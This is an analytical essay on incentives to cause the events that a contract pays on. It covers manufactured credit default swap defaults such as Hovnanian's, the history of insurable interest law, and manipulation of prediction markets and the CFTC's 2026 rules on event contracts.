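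If a single protection seller can also intervene, the liquidations stop. Suppose a company owes $100 million and is worth $70 million. In a liquidation the seller would owe the lender $100 million. It can instead put $30 million into the company to reduce the debt to $70 million, which the company can repay. The seller always prefers the rescue, so no company fails. Borrowing becomes cheaper, and in the simplest version the company invests as much as it would without taxes or bankruptcy costs. Lenders buy full cover because it gives the seller a strong reason to step in. The price of the CDS includes the expected cost of rescues.

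This result holds only if there are one or very few sellers and everyone knows how many. If buyers mistake a lone seller for one of many, the seller can charge a high price, as though a default were likely, and then prevent the default. Danis and Gamba make this argument only informally, but the banks that paid up to 90 cents on the dollar for cover on the Amherst bonds seem to have made a similar mistake.

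The model doesn't cover manufactured defaults, so it can't be used to justify what GSO did. Hovnanian's default would have moved money from protection sellers to GSO and the company without closing or saving any business. The wider damage would have been to CDS prices, which are meant to reflect the risk that a company cannot pay. Early in 2018 the price of Hovnanian's CDS implied that a default was nearly certain, while its bonds traded near face value because investors expected the company to repay them. Robert Pickel, a former head of ISDA, said in a statement supporting Solus's suit that nobody would be able to price CDS properly if manufactured defaults spread.

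### Changing the definition of a default

ISDA responded in July 2019 by amending its standard terms. Under the *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement*, a missed payment triggers the swap only if it results from a deterioration in the borrower's finances or causes one. Traders choose whether to include this condition in new contracts. A protocol published that August lets them add it to existing ones, according to Simmons & Simmons' *ISDA publishes Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Protocol*.

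A committee of dealers and investors decides whether a credit event has occurred, and ISDA's guidance lists signs that a default is not genuine. Hovnanian's plan showed most of them. The company had agreed to default so that someone could collect on a CDS, had enough cash to pay, and would miss a payment only to its own affiliate. It had also agreed to issue a new bond that would probably be the cheapest in the auction. Signs of a genuine default include hiring restructuring advisers, failing to refinance, and missing payments to many separate creditors.

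The supplement also has an optional rule for bonds designed to be cheap. A bond issued for less than 95% of its face value may count at first for only its issue price, with the amount rising gradually to face value as the bond nears maturity. If the bond was issued at 50 cents on the dollar, a protection buyer would have to hand over $200 of face value to claim on $100 of cover, and would gain nothing from the low price. But when a company exchanges old bonds for new ones, the rule bases the issue price on the old bonds' face value, not their market price. A company could therefore swap each $100 of 8% notes for $100 of 22-year notes paying 5%, and the new notes would still count in full.

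Other gaps remain. The committee has no duty to investigate and may presume that a default is genuine unless it has contrary information, so it could accept a default arranged in secret. ISDA (2019) argued in its consultation that doubt about whether the swaps will pay makes arranging a default less attractive. That is true for a buyer who has to make a cheap loan first, but the plan could still succeed. A default that really damages the borrower can also satisfy the new condition. A buyer would have to pay a company much more to accept such a default, but a large enough position might justify the payment.

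ISDA deliberately left one exception, for a company close to bankruptcy. Such a company may agree with hedged lenders to miss a payment, so that the lenders collect on their swaps and stop blocking a restructuring. Under the guidance, this agreement should generally count as serving the restructuring, even though the lenders are paid. The exception is a sensible answer to the empty creditor problem, but it comes at the expense of protection sellers. Codere might have qualified, depending on how close it was to bankruptcy.

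The change does not address defaults that come about in other ways. In February 2019 the hedge fund Aurelius, which held protection on the telecoms company Windstream, won a court ruling that Windstream had breached the terms of a bond. Within days Windstream filed for bankruptcy, which is itself a credit event. The change also does not affect sellers of protection who finance a borrower until their contracts expire, or who move its debt to where the contracts no longer cover it.

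Regulators have wider powers than ISDA but have used them cautiously. In June 2019 the heads of the SEC, the CFTC and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority promised to work together against "opportunistic strategies" in credit derivatives, as Jones Day (2019) reported. The SEC's Rule 9j-1, in force since August 2023, prohibits fraud and manipulation involving CDS on single companies. It covers attempts as well as completed schemes, and interference with the payments due under a swap. The SEC (2023) said it adopted the rule partly in response to manufactured defaults and sellers' efforts to move debt away from the company named in a swap. But it did not say which of these strategies are illegal, and LSTA, the loan market's trade body, complained about the lack of clarity.

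The SEC had also proposed requiring anyone with a very large swap position to disclose it. The disclosure would have included holdings of the underlying debt, according to AIMA, a trade body for hedge funds. Borrowers and protection sellers could then have seen who stood to gain from a default. Bolton and Oehmke had recommended disclosure, as had Danis and Gamba. The SEC dropped the proposal in June 2025, with no plan to issue a final version (*Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions*, 2025).

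### What the bargain cost

The Hovnanian figures can be put into the incentive condition, *d*(*N* − *L*) > *c* + *qF*. The payout *N* was about $166 million. GSO's loss *L* was close to zero, because a missed payment to Hovnanian's subsidiary would have cost GSO nothing. If the agreement raised the chance of a default by 90 percentage points (*d* = 0.9), the expected gain *d*(*N* − *L*) was about $150 million.

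GSO's main cost was the cheap loan. By lending $132.5 million at 5% instead of 10.6%, it gave up about $7.4 million a year for nine years, a present value of roughly $42 million. If Hovnanian borrowed the full $212.5 million on offer, the cost was about $67 million. Ignoring smaller concessions, the plan would have been unprofitable only if the expected penalty exceeded roughly $80 million.

GSO had little reason to expect a penalty of that size. It could buy the default from the borrower, the one party entitled to decide whether to pay, without breaking into anything or deceiving the borrower. Hovnanian disclosed in its securities filings four months in advance that it would miss the payment, although Solus complained that the filings concealed GSO's swap position and the purpose of the deal. GSO faced a lawsuit, a warning from a regulator with doubtful authority over the contracts, and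 a lot of bad publicity.

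## Why insurance law requires a stake in the thing insured

GSO would have lost nothing from the missed payment it arranged with Hovnanian, so an ordinary insurance policy would not have paid out. Under the indemnity principle, an insurance payout may not exceed the loss suffered. The law also treats a policy as valid only if the policyholder has an insurable interest, which is a real stake in the thing insured.

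### Ships first, then lives

In the early eighteenth century, people in England could insure ships in which they had no financial interest. Their policies included a clause making the policy itself conclusive proof of interest, and judges were reluctant to override this clause, according to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Insurance Contract Law* (2015). The Marine Insurance Act 1745 voided any marine policy held without an interest, and any policy containing such a clause. Parliament stated in the preamble that these policies had led to "great numbers of ships" being "fraudulently lost or destroyed".

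For another thirty years people went on insuring the lives of strangers. George II, Robert Walpole and Admiral Byng were popular choices. Byng was shot by a firing squad in 1757 after he failed to relieve Minorca, and people who had insured his life claimed on their policies. Newspapers printed the odds of public figures surviving, and many people believed that reading their own odds hastened these figures' deaths. The *Life Assurance Act 1774* voided any insurance on a life, or on "any other event", in which the policyholder had no interest. It also required the policy to name whoever would benefit, and limited the payout to the value of that person's interest. The Act did not cover insurance on ships or goods.

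Legal writers disagree about whether Parliament was more worried about gambling or about crime. Loshin (2007), in *Insurance Law's Hapless Busybody*, argues that gambling was the main target of both Acts, and that American courts later made murder and destruction the main concern. *Insurable Interest* (2008), a staff paper from the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, which recommend law reforms in Britain, puts the fear of murder and destruction first and treats gambling as a separate worry. Parliament complained of wagering in both preambles but mentioned deliberate destruction only in the marine one. This fits the opportunities policyholders had, since a merchant could arrange for a captain to lose a ship, but few of those who had bet on the king's life could get near him.

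### A tanner's policy and a patient's policy

In 1872 Henry Grosser, a 27-year-old tanner from Kentucky, took out a $5,000 policy on his own life. He immediately signed nine-tenths of it over to a partnership called the Scioto Trust Association, which agreed to pay the premiums. He died about eighteen months later. The association collected the $5,000 and gave his widow the remaining tenth, minus what he had owed the association.

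The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Warnock v. Davis* (1881). The Court let the association keep only the money it had advanced, with interest, and gave the rest to Grosser's estate. Nobody accused the association of harming him, but the Court objected that policies held by people with no reason to want the insured alive "have a tendency to create a desire for the event". A family tie or a debt would count as a reason, but a debt justified only limited cover. The Court cited its earlier ruling against a creditor who was owed $70 and had collected on a $3,000 policy.

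Thirty years later, in Grigsby v. Russell (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a stranger to keep the whole payout. John Burchard had needed money for an operation and sold his existing policy to a Dr Grigsby for $100 and a promise to pay the premiums. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Court, agreed that someone who insures a stranger has "a sinister counter-interest in having the life come to an end". He thought the temptation existed even when the policyholder had an insurable interest, but that requiring one restricted policies to people who were less likely than "criminals at large" to kill the person insured. Burchard had added another safeguard by choosing the buyer himself. Grosser's policy was different, Holmes said, because its purpose from the start was to benefit a stranger.

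### Why a capped payout removes the gain

The indemnity principle limits the payout *N* to the loss *L*, so the left-hand side of the incentive condition, *d*(*N* − *L*) > *c* + *qF*, is never above zero, no matter how much cover the holder has bought or how easily they can cause the event. Someone with no stake loses nothing, so *L* is zero and they can collect nothing.

A 2008 paper by staff of the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission suggested that insurance against actual losses, such as property insurance, could do without a separate insurable interest rule. A company that loses nothing when a van is destroyed cannot claim for it, so it has no reason to destroy the van. The Gambling Act 2005 may already have accidentally removed the rule for such policies in English law by making wagers enforceable. But most of those who responded to the paper wanted to keep the rule, the Commissions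 later reported.

Life insurance is different because it pays a fixed sum, and nobody measures the policyholder's loss. Only the insurable interest rule keeps the payout from exceeding that loss, and in England the rule is loose. Husbands and wives may insure each other for any amount, and they need an interest only when the policy begins. *Life insurance and economic abuse* (Davey and Timpson, 2023) quotes a woman who discovered, eleven years after separating from her husband, that he had held a policy on her life for ten years. The payout had stayed the same even though his stake in her survival had presumably shrunk a good deal since they married.

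### When the payout exceeds the real loss

Property policies can fail in the same way if the insured value is more than the owner would lose. In late 1781 the crew of the slave ship Zong threw more than 130 enslaved Africans into the sea. The law treated the captives as cargo, and the ship's owners, a Liverpool syndicate, claimed £30 for each of them. Insurers did not cover captives who died of disease, but they did cover cargo thrown overboard out of necessity to save the rest. The owners said the ship had been running out of water, and a jury found in their favour. In Gregson v. Gilbert (1783) the judges ordered a new trial after hearing that rain had fallen during the killings. No record of a second trial survives, and nobody was prosecuted for murder.

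The owners had an insurable interest as the law then defined it, and £30 was no more than a healthy captive would have sold for in Jamaica. But disease was spreading on the ship, and the owners bore the loss if a captive died of it, whereas they could claim £30 if the crew threw that person overboard. For anyone the crew expected to die before the sale, *L* was therefore close to zero, and so was the penalty *F*. Critics of the owners argued at the time that collecting the insurance was the real motive for the killings. Parliament later barred insurers from paying for captives thrown overboard.

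A building's owner can end up over-insured without planning to. Suppose someone insures a warehouse for the $500,000 it would cost to rebuild, and the district then declines until the warehouse would sell for only $300,000. If the insurer pays cash, a fire leaves the owner $200,000 better off. If setting the fire costs $10,000 and getting caught would cost $1 million, arson is profitable on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 19%.

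Insurers can remove most of this gain by paying the full rebuilding cost only to owners who rebuild. But about twenty American states have "valued policy" laws, which require an insurer to pay the full amount stated in the policy after a total loss, even if the building was worth less. Legislators wanted to stop insurers from charging premiums on an inflated value and then disputing that value after a fire. The laws also give insurers a reason to check values before they sell a policy, but an owner who still manages to insure a building for more than it is worth can profit from a fire.

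### Policies that investors buy on strangers' lives

Holmes's reasoning covers a sale to someone the insured person trusts. It fits less well when banks and investment funds buy life policies in large numbers. *Catalysts for Clarification* (Bloink, 2010) describes this practice as growing. An insured person who sells to a broker may never learn who ends up with the policy, and as Martin (2011) points out, the investor does best if the insured person dies quickly.

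Suppose an investor holds a $1 million policy on someone's life, pays $40,000 a year in premiums and expects the insured person to live for ten years. At an interest rate of 6%, the payout is worth about $558,000 today and the premiums cost about $294,000, so the policy is worth about $264,000. If the insured person died tomorrow, the investor would receive $1 million, a gain of about $736,000, and would suffer no loss from the death to offset it.

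The extremely severe penalty for murder, on the other side of the inequality, restrains the investor. A fund can act only through employees, who would risk life in prison for a profit that went mostly to other people. Hanson found that individuals trading their own money commit most sabotage, which suggests that a private buyer with a single policy is more dangerous than a bank with a thousand.

Insurers have fought policies on strangers' lives mainly by refusing to pay. The National Law Review's *Sun Life Assurance v. U.S. Bank* describes a case in which an insurer refused a bank's claim on such a policy. A federal district court applying Wisconsin law ordered the insurer to pay, with interest and damages for the delay.

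Loshin thinks the insurable interest rule encourages insurers to sell dangerous policies. An insurer can collect premiums for years and question the policyholder's interest only when the policyholder makes a claim. Suppose an insurer expects to pay $100,000 on a doubtful policy but thinks there is an even chance that a court will declare it void. Its expected cost is only $50,000, so it can profitably sell the policy for $70,000. Without the rule, it would have to charge more than $100,000 or turn the buyer away. Loshin would therefore abolish the rule and leave insurers to bear the cost of the risks they accept. Australia has abolished it, according to the Commissions' staff.

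This is a good criticism of a rule that courts apply only after someone has died. It is a weaker argument for having no rule, because an insurer risks only the payout while the insured person risks their life. Even an insurer that had to honour every policy would therefore take too little care over who bought them. An American court addressed this more directly in Liberty National Life v. Weldon (1957), when it made an insurer pay damages for the death of a two-year-old girl because the insurer had failed to check her relationship to the policyholder. The policyholder, an aunt by marriage, had poisoned her for the insurance money. According to Davey and Timpson, no English court has recognised such a claim.

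Macey and Enriques's proposal on prediction markets depends on blocking a bad contract before any harm occurs. The insurable interest doctrine often fails to do that in insurance, but an exchange can because it decides what to list before anyone trades.

### How often people kill or burn for the money

Davey (2014), in *Dial M for moral hazard*, looked at actual cases and found that murder for life insurance is rare. It occurs in all social classes and in every kind of relationship, including marriage, which the courts have treated as a safeguard. A close relationship gives people a reason to want someone alive, but it also gives them the opportunity to kill and, as Loshin notes, an innocent explanation for holding the policy. Nearly all the evidence comes from places that require a stake in the insured person's life, so the low number of murders doesn't show that the rule is unnecessary.

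Arson is harder to count because investigators often cannot establish who set a fire or why. A count would also need to separate owners who burned an over-insured building from those who were simply desperate for cash. The indemnity principle does not remove the second motive, because a bankrupt owner may prefer $300,000 now to a building worth $300,000 that nobody will buy for a year.

Requiring a stake also doesn't stop outsiders who have no policy but can get hold of someone else's payout. Siegelman and Parchomovsky (2020) give examples in *Moral Hazard Due to Parties Other Than Insureds*. Sicilian gangsters took out policies in the names of homeless people and drug addicts and then broke their limbs. In the United States, some brokers who supplied patients to drug rehabilitation centres persuaded recovering addicts to relapse so that the centres could bill their insurers again. Private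 insurance claims for treating opioid users rose from $75 million in 2011 to $650 million in 2014, though much of the increase may have come from genuine claims. Kidnappings have tended to fall where governments banned kidnap insurance, but Siegelman and Parchomovsky admit that this evidence is not robust.

In the Sicilian and rehabilitation cases, the insured person had an obvious stake in their own health, but someone else caused the harm and took the money. An insurable interest protects the thing insured only if the person with that interest also controls what happens and keeps the payout.

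### Attempts to apply the rule to credit default swaps

CDS buyers need no insurable interest because lawyers kept the contracts outside insurance law. In 1997 the barrister Robin Potts advised ISDA that a CDS is not insurance in English law, since the seller must pay whether or not the buyer has suffered a loss. The reasoning is circular in effect, because the 1774 Act was meant to prevent contracts that pay regardless of the buyer's loss, yet paying regardless of loss is what takes them outside insurance law. In 2008 the Commissions' staff wrote that fixed-sum property policies would look much like credit derivatives if buyers needed no interest in the property.

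New York regulators ran into the same difficulty. In September 2008 the state announced that it would treat a CDS as insurance if the buyer owned the debt it covered. From January 2009, sellers of these swaps would have needed an insurer's licence. Naked swaps, whose buyers didn't own the debt and so had a stronger reason to want a default, would have stayed outside the plan because they didn't resemble insurance. A federal law passed in 2000 also prevented the state from banning them as gambling. The plan would have made CDS more expensive for lenders protecting debt they owned, without restricting speculators. New York shelved it in November 2008, when federal regulators announced plans of their own, and in 2010 Congress prohibited states from regulating swaps as insurance.

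The European Union has banned naked positions since November 2012, but only in CDS on government debt. Investors may buy these swaps only to hedge government bonds or other assets whose value tends to move with the bonds, such as shares in the country's banks. Market makers are exempt, and national regulators can suspend the ban if their government's bond market stops working properly.

The main fear behind the ban was that speculators would drive up the price of protection and frighten lenders, who would then charge the government more and make a default more likely. Sabotage was a lesser concern. No hedge fund can make Italy default in the way that GSO could pay Hovnanian to. The International Monetary Fund examined the fear about speculators in April 2013 and found that CDS prices and bond yields mostly reflected the same economic conditions. It concluded that the evidence did not support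 a ban.

Germany had imposed its own ban in May 2010, and protection on Greece, Ireland and Portugal cost more at the end of that year than before the ban. This is weak evidence, because traders could still buy the swaps in London. The effect of the wider ban is also hard to isolate. Trading in the main index of western European government CDS dwindled, but the European Central Bank's promise in the summer of 2012 to support the euro reduced demand for protection at about the same time.

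The argument for allowing naked buyers is that hedgers need them. A bondholder who wants to sell protection it no longer needs must find a buyer quickly, and other bondholders may not want any that day. Naked buyers also have a reason to look for bad news about a borrower and trade on it, which moves the price of protection toward the true risk. With fewer naked buyers, dealers have more trouble offloading positions, so they charge hedgers more. This argument is stronger for government debt, where a single buyer can do little to cause a default, than for the debt of a small company that one fund can pay to default.

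Requiring CDS buyers to own the debt would not have solved the problems with company debt either. The lender with $100 million of bonds and $100 million of CDS would meet the requirement and still gain $30 million by choosing bankruptcy over a restructuring. GSO owned $126.8 million of Hovnanian's notes. If the law had limited GSO's protection to that amount, its payout would have fallen from about $166 million to about $63 million. On the same assumptions as before, its expected gain would have been $57 million. That is more than the $42 million cost of the smaller loan but less than the $67 million cost of the larger one.

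A full indemnity rule would have stopped the scheme, but it would also have required every CDS buyer to prove a loss after a default, and sellers could have disputed each claim. Traders could no longer have settled thousands of identical contracts at one auction price, and a buyer whose hedge was approximate might have collected nothing.

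## Prediction markets whose traders can change the result

Prediction markets can settle thousands of identical contracts because nobody has to prove a loss. An event contract pays the same $1 to a trader who is hedging and to one who would lose nothing from the event itself. For the second trader, *L* is zero in the incentive condition, *d*(*N* − *L*) > *c* + *qF*.

### The Policy Analysis Market

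In 2003 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, was funding a prediction market on the Middle East called the Policy Analysis Market. Its subjects included regime stability, coups and assassinations, according to Macey and Enriques, and one example shown to Congress was a biological weapons attack on Israel. The press reported on the project that July, and the Pentagon cancelled it within days.

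The economist Joseph Stiglitz complained that traders could profit from a North Korean attack or the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Tom Daschle, who led the Senate Democrats, said the market "could provide an incentive to actually commit acts of terrorism". A terrorist could buy "Yes" contracts on an attack, carry it out and collect the winnings.

Robin Hanson, who had worked on the market's design, replied that the designers planned to limit bets to tens of dollars, far too little to motivate an attack. He also argued that a plotter who traded would give the authorities a clue, and that better forecasts of violence would be worth having.

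His point about stakes was right for the market as planned. A plotter who spent $50 on "Yes" contracts at 5 cents each would collect $1,000 after an attack. Hardly anyone would commit mass murder for a $950 profit, though someone who already meant to would have that much more to spend.

Today's markets allow much larger bets. Trading on CFTC-registered prediction markets passed $25 billion in 2025. Macey and Enriques cite trades on whether Nicolás Maduro would be out of power in Venezuela by 31 January 2026. Those trades made about $485,000 on an outlay of $38,533. In April 2026 US authorities accused an American soldier of using classified information about a military operation to trade Maduro contracts on an unregistered platform. They did not accuse him of causing Maduro's removal, but the contracts would have paid just as much to someone who could arrange it.

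Hanson's argument about surveillance has some support. Gómez-Cram and colleagues, whose work Macey and Enriques summarise, flagged 967 likely insiders among about 1.72 million accounts. The insiders had typically opened their accounts a few days before the event and stopped trading after it. On markets that run on a public blockchain, anyone can see the trades, though not who owns the account. Public trading records help investigators to punish a trader afterwards, but they do less to prevent an attack, especially by someone who expects to die and so has no penalty to fear.

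A market's price is less informative when the people who know better cannot trade on what they know. Traders who push a price away from the truth usually lose money to better-informed traders, who correct it. In laboratory experiments by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, informed traders often earned more when a manipulator was present. But the CFTC noted in its June 2026 proposal that governments keep what they know about planned attacks from the public. Plotters could buy "No" contracts to make a target look safe, and the officials who knew better could not lawfully trade against them.

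A market on one specific attack is therefore likely to forecast badly, and a small group can cause the attack. A market on whether a government will fall is less likely to forecast badly, and its outcome is harder for a small group to cause. Similarly, Macey and Enriques would forbid a contract on a biological attack but see no problem with one on regime change in Iran.

### Traders who decide the outcome themselves

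Most known cases of manipulation are much less serious than terrorism. In February 2026 the former congressman George Santos traded contracts on whether he would attend that year's State of the Union address. The CFTC found that he had also tried to move the price in his favour by posting misleading statements about his plans. In a consent order of 31 July 2026, it required him to give up $17,569.98 and pay a $17,500 penalty, and banned him from trading for three years.

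A trader who controls an outcome can profit both from deciding it and from lying about it beforehand. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain person attends an event, and it trades at 50 cents. That person announces that they are staying at home, buys the contract after its price falls to 20 cents, then attends and collects $1. They make 80 cents per contract, instead of the 50 cents they would have made without the announcement.

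The fine in the Santos case was about equal to the gain, which is too little to deter someone who will probably escape detection. Someone who expects to make $17,570, and who would have to return it and pay a $17,500 fine if caught, still profits on average if the chance of getting caught is below one half. At a one-in-ten chance, the fine would have to exceed about $158,000 to remove the expected gain. This calculation leaves out the trading ban and the embarrassment, which may matter more to some people than the money.

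In November 2025 federal prosecutors charged two Major League Baseball pitchers with rigging individual pitches so that bettors working with them could win wagers on a pitch's speed or result. Prosecutors put the bettors' winnings at more than $400,000, and filed a revised indictment in February 2026. A pitcher controls his own pitch almost completely, so *d* is large. One bad pitch seldom decides a game, so *c* is close to zero. Since a rigged pitch looks normal, investigators have to look for unusual betting, and large bets are easier to notice than small ones. This limits how much a careful cheat can win on a single pitch, but he can still rig many pitches.

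Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, changed the result of a market without any apparent bet of his own. People had wagered on which words he would say during an earnings call in October 2025. He ended the call by reading out the list, so anyone who had bet against those words lost money.

Macey and Enriques distinguish such cases from contracts that reward murder or arson. When Santos attends a speech or Armstrong says "blockchain", the only people harmed are the other traders and the exchange. They suggest that exchanges could decide for themselves whether to list a contract if manipulating it could not harm the public.

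They also argue that contracts on who wins a game are safer than contracts on a single pitch, partly because a cheat cannot know whether other cheats are working for the opposite result. This is plausible for a team sport with dozens of participants, but less so for a small group, because in Chakraborty and Das's model the second trader sometimes profits more by joining the first than by opposing her.

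### Changing the record instead of the event

Event contracts settle on a published record of the event, such as a sensor reading, an official announcement or a price. Altering the record can be much easier than altering the event. For example, one person may be able to heat the thermometer used to settle a contract on the temperature in Paris.

A suspected case of a trader changing the result came to light in April 2026. Bets on the weather in Paris depended on a temperature sensor at one of the city's airports, and one bettor turned about $120 into $21,000. If they bought all their contracts at one price, they paid about 0.6 cents for each $1 of payout, which implies that the temperature they bet on had been given a chance of well under 1%.

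Long shots are especially attractive to someone who can fake the result. If each contract pays $1, a stake *s* at price *p* buys *s*/*p* contracts, so a trader who is certain to win makes *s*(1/*p* − 1). A $120 stake makes $120 on an even bet and nearly $21,000 at a price of 0.57 cents. But the manipulator can only win what other traders are willing to bet, and few people offer large amounts against an outcome that looks almost impossible.

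Traders can also tamper with financial prices. Macey and Enriques cite evidence from short-lived contracts that settle on the price of a cryptocurrency. Trading in the currency jumps during the few moments that determine the settlement price, and most of the price change then reverses, as one would expect if traders were pushing the price just long enough to win their bets. Such traders would lose money on the currency by buying high and selling low, but they would still profit if the contracts paid more than they lost.

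Better settlement rules can make tampering harder. If a weather contract settled on the median of five sensors at different sites, a manipulator would have to tamper with at least three. If a cryptocurrency contract settled on an average over several hours, a manipulator would have to hold the price up for much longer. Limits on the size of bets also help, because they reduce the reward for moving a market price without changing the cost.

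In its June 2026 proposal, the CFTC asks whether the criteria for settling certain sensitive contracts are clear, objective and publicly verifiable. Such criteria protect well against disputes but not against tampering, because a reading from a single airport thermometer can have all three qualities and still be false.

Tampering with a record to win a bet can also harm people who have never traded. For example, pilots use air temperature to calculate how an aircraft will perform on take-off, so a false reading could mislead them.

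### Paying for forecasts without paying for harm

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, employees who are allowed to bet on a project waste effort working against each other, and the company bears the loss. The company could ban everyone on the project from betting, but they know the most about it. Chakraborty and Das found that when traders who can influence the result coordinate on one outcome, the price no longer reveals their private information.

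Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) showed in *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* that a sponsor can buy honest forecasts without giving any forecaster a reason to cause harm, but that doing so is expensive.

Suppose a government asks people for the probability of an attack and pays each of them $100 minus $100 times the square of their error. The error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if an attack happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who says 90% has an error of 0.1 if there is an attack and receives $99. If there is no attack, the error is 0.9 and the forecaster receives $19. Under this rule, people earn the most, on average, by reporting the probability they believe.

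The forecaster who said 90% is now $80 better off if the attack happens. The government can correct this by paying every forecaster a $100 bonus if there is no attack.

| Forecast | Payment after an attack | Payment without an attack, no bonus | Payment without an attack, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $9.75 | $99.75 | $199.75 |
| 90% | $99 | $19 | $119 |
| 100% | $100 | $0 | $100 |

With the bonus, no forecast pays more after an attack than without one. People have the same reason to forecast honestly as before, because the bonus does not depend on what they predict. A smaller bonus would not be enough. With an $80 bonus, someone who had forecast a 100% chance of an attack would receive $100 after an attack and only $80 without one.

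The government has to offer this bonus to everyone who might be able to cause an attack and, because attacks are rare, pay it almost every time. With a thousand forecasters, the bonuses alone cost $100,000. A market with an automated market maker is far cheaper to sponsor because it can pay each trader only for improving on the previous price, which limits the sponsor's total loss however many people trade.

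Shi and colleagues proved that, with *n* forecasters, any mechanism that never rewards harm must in the worst case cost roughly *n* times as much as one without this safeguard.

This method also needs a sponsor to fund it. When traders bet only against each other, the losers' money goes to the winners, so any contract on an attack leaves someone better off if the attack happens. The bonus offsets only the government's own payments, so it would not discourage a forecaster who had a $485,000 bet on another platform.

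### American law on contracts about violence and crime

US law instead relies on forbidding certain contracts. A statute lets the CFTC block event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that is illegal under federal or state law, if the agency finds them contrary to the public interest. Lawyers often call this provision the "Special Rule" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations*, 2026).

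In 2011 the CFTC turned this power into a ban on all five categories. The agency did not define the categories or specifically require a finding about the public interest. According to the law firm Cahill, nearly every attempt to apply the ban led to a dispute. In 2012 and 2023 the agency blocked election contracts, partly because it considered betting on elections to be gaming. A federal court rejected that reasoning in the 2023 case. In 2024 the CFTC proposed another categorical ban, which it withdrew in February 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*).

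The CFTC's June 2026 proposal was narrower. Under it, a contract "involves" one of the listed activities only if an occurrence within that activity determines whether the contract pays. The CFTC would then decide whether such a contract is contrary to the public interest.

| The contract pays if | Does it involve a listed activity? |
|---|---|
| An individual murders someone | Yes, unlawful activity |
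| A court convicts Bernard Madoff of securities fraud | No, because a conviction is a lawful act |
| Iran starts an armed conflict in the Strait of Hormuz | Yes, war |
| A certain volume of oil passes through the strait | No, because the contract measures shipping |
| Maduro is out of office by a certain date, for any reason | Yes, because an assassination would count |
| Maduro leaves office through an election, resignation, lawful removal, negotiation or natural death | No |

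Whether a contract is classed as being about war or shipping makes little difference to incentives. Someone paid if oil traffic fell below a certain level could profit by attacking tankers, even though the contract never mentions an attack. The proposal is stricter about a contract on whether Iran's uranium enrichment facilities remain functional, which it classes as involving war because military action could disable them. The same reasoning seems to apply to the oil contract.

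Rewriting the Maduro contract so that "Yes" does not pay if he is assassinated removes the incentive for "Yes" holders to kill him, but creates one for "No" holders. If he were about to resign, a "No" holder would expect to lose, and could win by having him killed first. The exchange could remove this incentive by settling the contract at the last price before the killing, provided that the price had not already moved in anticipation. Such clauses have to be clear in advance. Macey and Enriques note that the settlement of a contract on whether Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's Supreme Leader proved "extremely problematic".

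The proposal's rule about indirect causes covers only terrorism, assassination and war. A contract on a website outage could pay out because a disgruntled engineer committed a crime, but it is not clear from the proposal that this possibility brings the contract under the Special Rule. Exchanges must still meet a separate legal requirement that no contract they list be "readily susceptible to manipulation".

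The CFTC distinguished contracts on specific crimes from contracts on general crime rates. It considered a contract on a specific federal crime "highly likely" to be contrary to the public interest. It argued that people with useful information about a planned crime should give it privately to the police, and that publicity about the contract might inspire imitators. Contracts on crime rates across a whole area over a long period could help insurers and other businesses plan, without rewarding any particular crime.

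An all-or-nothing contract can become dangerous near its end. Suppose a contract pays $1 million if a city records at least 10,500 burglaries in a year. One more burglary in January makes almost no difference, but if the count stands at 10,499 on 31 December, one more decides the whole payout. A contract that paid $100 for each recorded burglary above 10,000 would avoid this jump, because one extra burglary could never earn its holder more than $100 per contract. Police staff could still alter the count by reclassifying cases.

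The CFTC approved a final rule on 4 December 2026 (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). According to Gayed, it keeps the proposal's narrower meaning of "involve". The rule does not automatically prohibit any of the five categories, but the agency expects to find that contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war are contrary to the public interest in the overwhelming majority of cases (EconoTimes, *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts*, 2026).

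The review must begin within ten days of the contract's listing and end within 90 days, unless the exchange agrees to an extension. If the CFTC has not issued an order by then, the contract may stay on the market. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register.

### Refusing the contract or punishing the conduct

Macey and Enriques want exchanges and the CFTC to consider more than violence and crime when deciding which contracts to allow. They propose a presumption against listing any contract on a trader's own acts, a referee's discretionary calls, or a statement or decision that one person controls. The presumption would also cover contracts settled with data from a compromised source, and contracts on events that would do grave harm and are of little value to forecast.

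An exchange could overcome the presumption by excluding people who can influence the event, limiting the size of positions, or having someone independent verify the result. It could also show that the stakes are trivial or that people need the contract for hedging. Contracts on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, for example, would pass because a well-insulated committee makes those decisions and many businesses have reason to hedge against them.

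Their main argument for banning a contract is that if nobody can buy it, it gives nobody a reason to cause the event. A prosecutor then never has to prove, for example, why a pitcher missed the strike zone. They also think a ban would do little harm, because prediction markets do not raise money for businesses and traders have so far made little use of them for hedging.

Turk and colleagues, whom Macey and Enriques cite as taking the opposing view, would enforce aggressively against manipulators after the event. They would make it an offence to change an outcome to win a bet, so a prosecutor would not have to show that the trader had also deceived someone. Honest traders could keep contracts they find useful or entertaining, and regulators would not have to guess in advance which of thousands of contracts someone might rig.

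The CFTC also warns that if a ban stops Americans from trading a popular contract on a registered exchange, some will trade it on a foreign platform with less supervision. The Maduro case partly supports this, since the soldier allegedly used an unregistered platform. But US authorities charged him within four months, so they can still reach some offshore traders. A ban would also make large bets harder to place if it left fewer people on the remaining platforms willing to take the other side.

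Punishment works best when the harm is small and the trader is easy to identify. Santos's trades fit that description, although a larger fine would have been a better deterrent. The new rule on identity data that Tupikova describes should make such cases easier to detect. Exchanges could also ban people from trading on their own conduct, though they could still use a friend's account.

Macey and Enriques have the stronger case on contracts that reward serious harm to outsiders. A fine cannot undo an attack or a blackout, and the people most willing to cause one may be the least afraid of punishment. The person best able to predict a specific act of sabotage is the one planning it, so forecasts of such acts would seldom be valuable enough to justify the risk.

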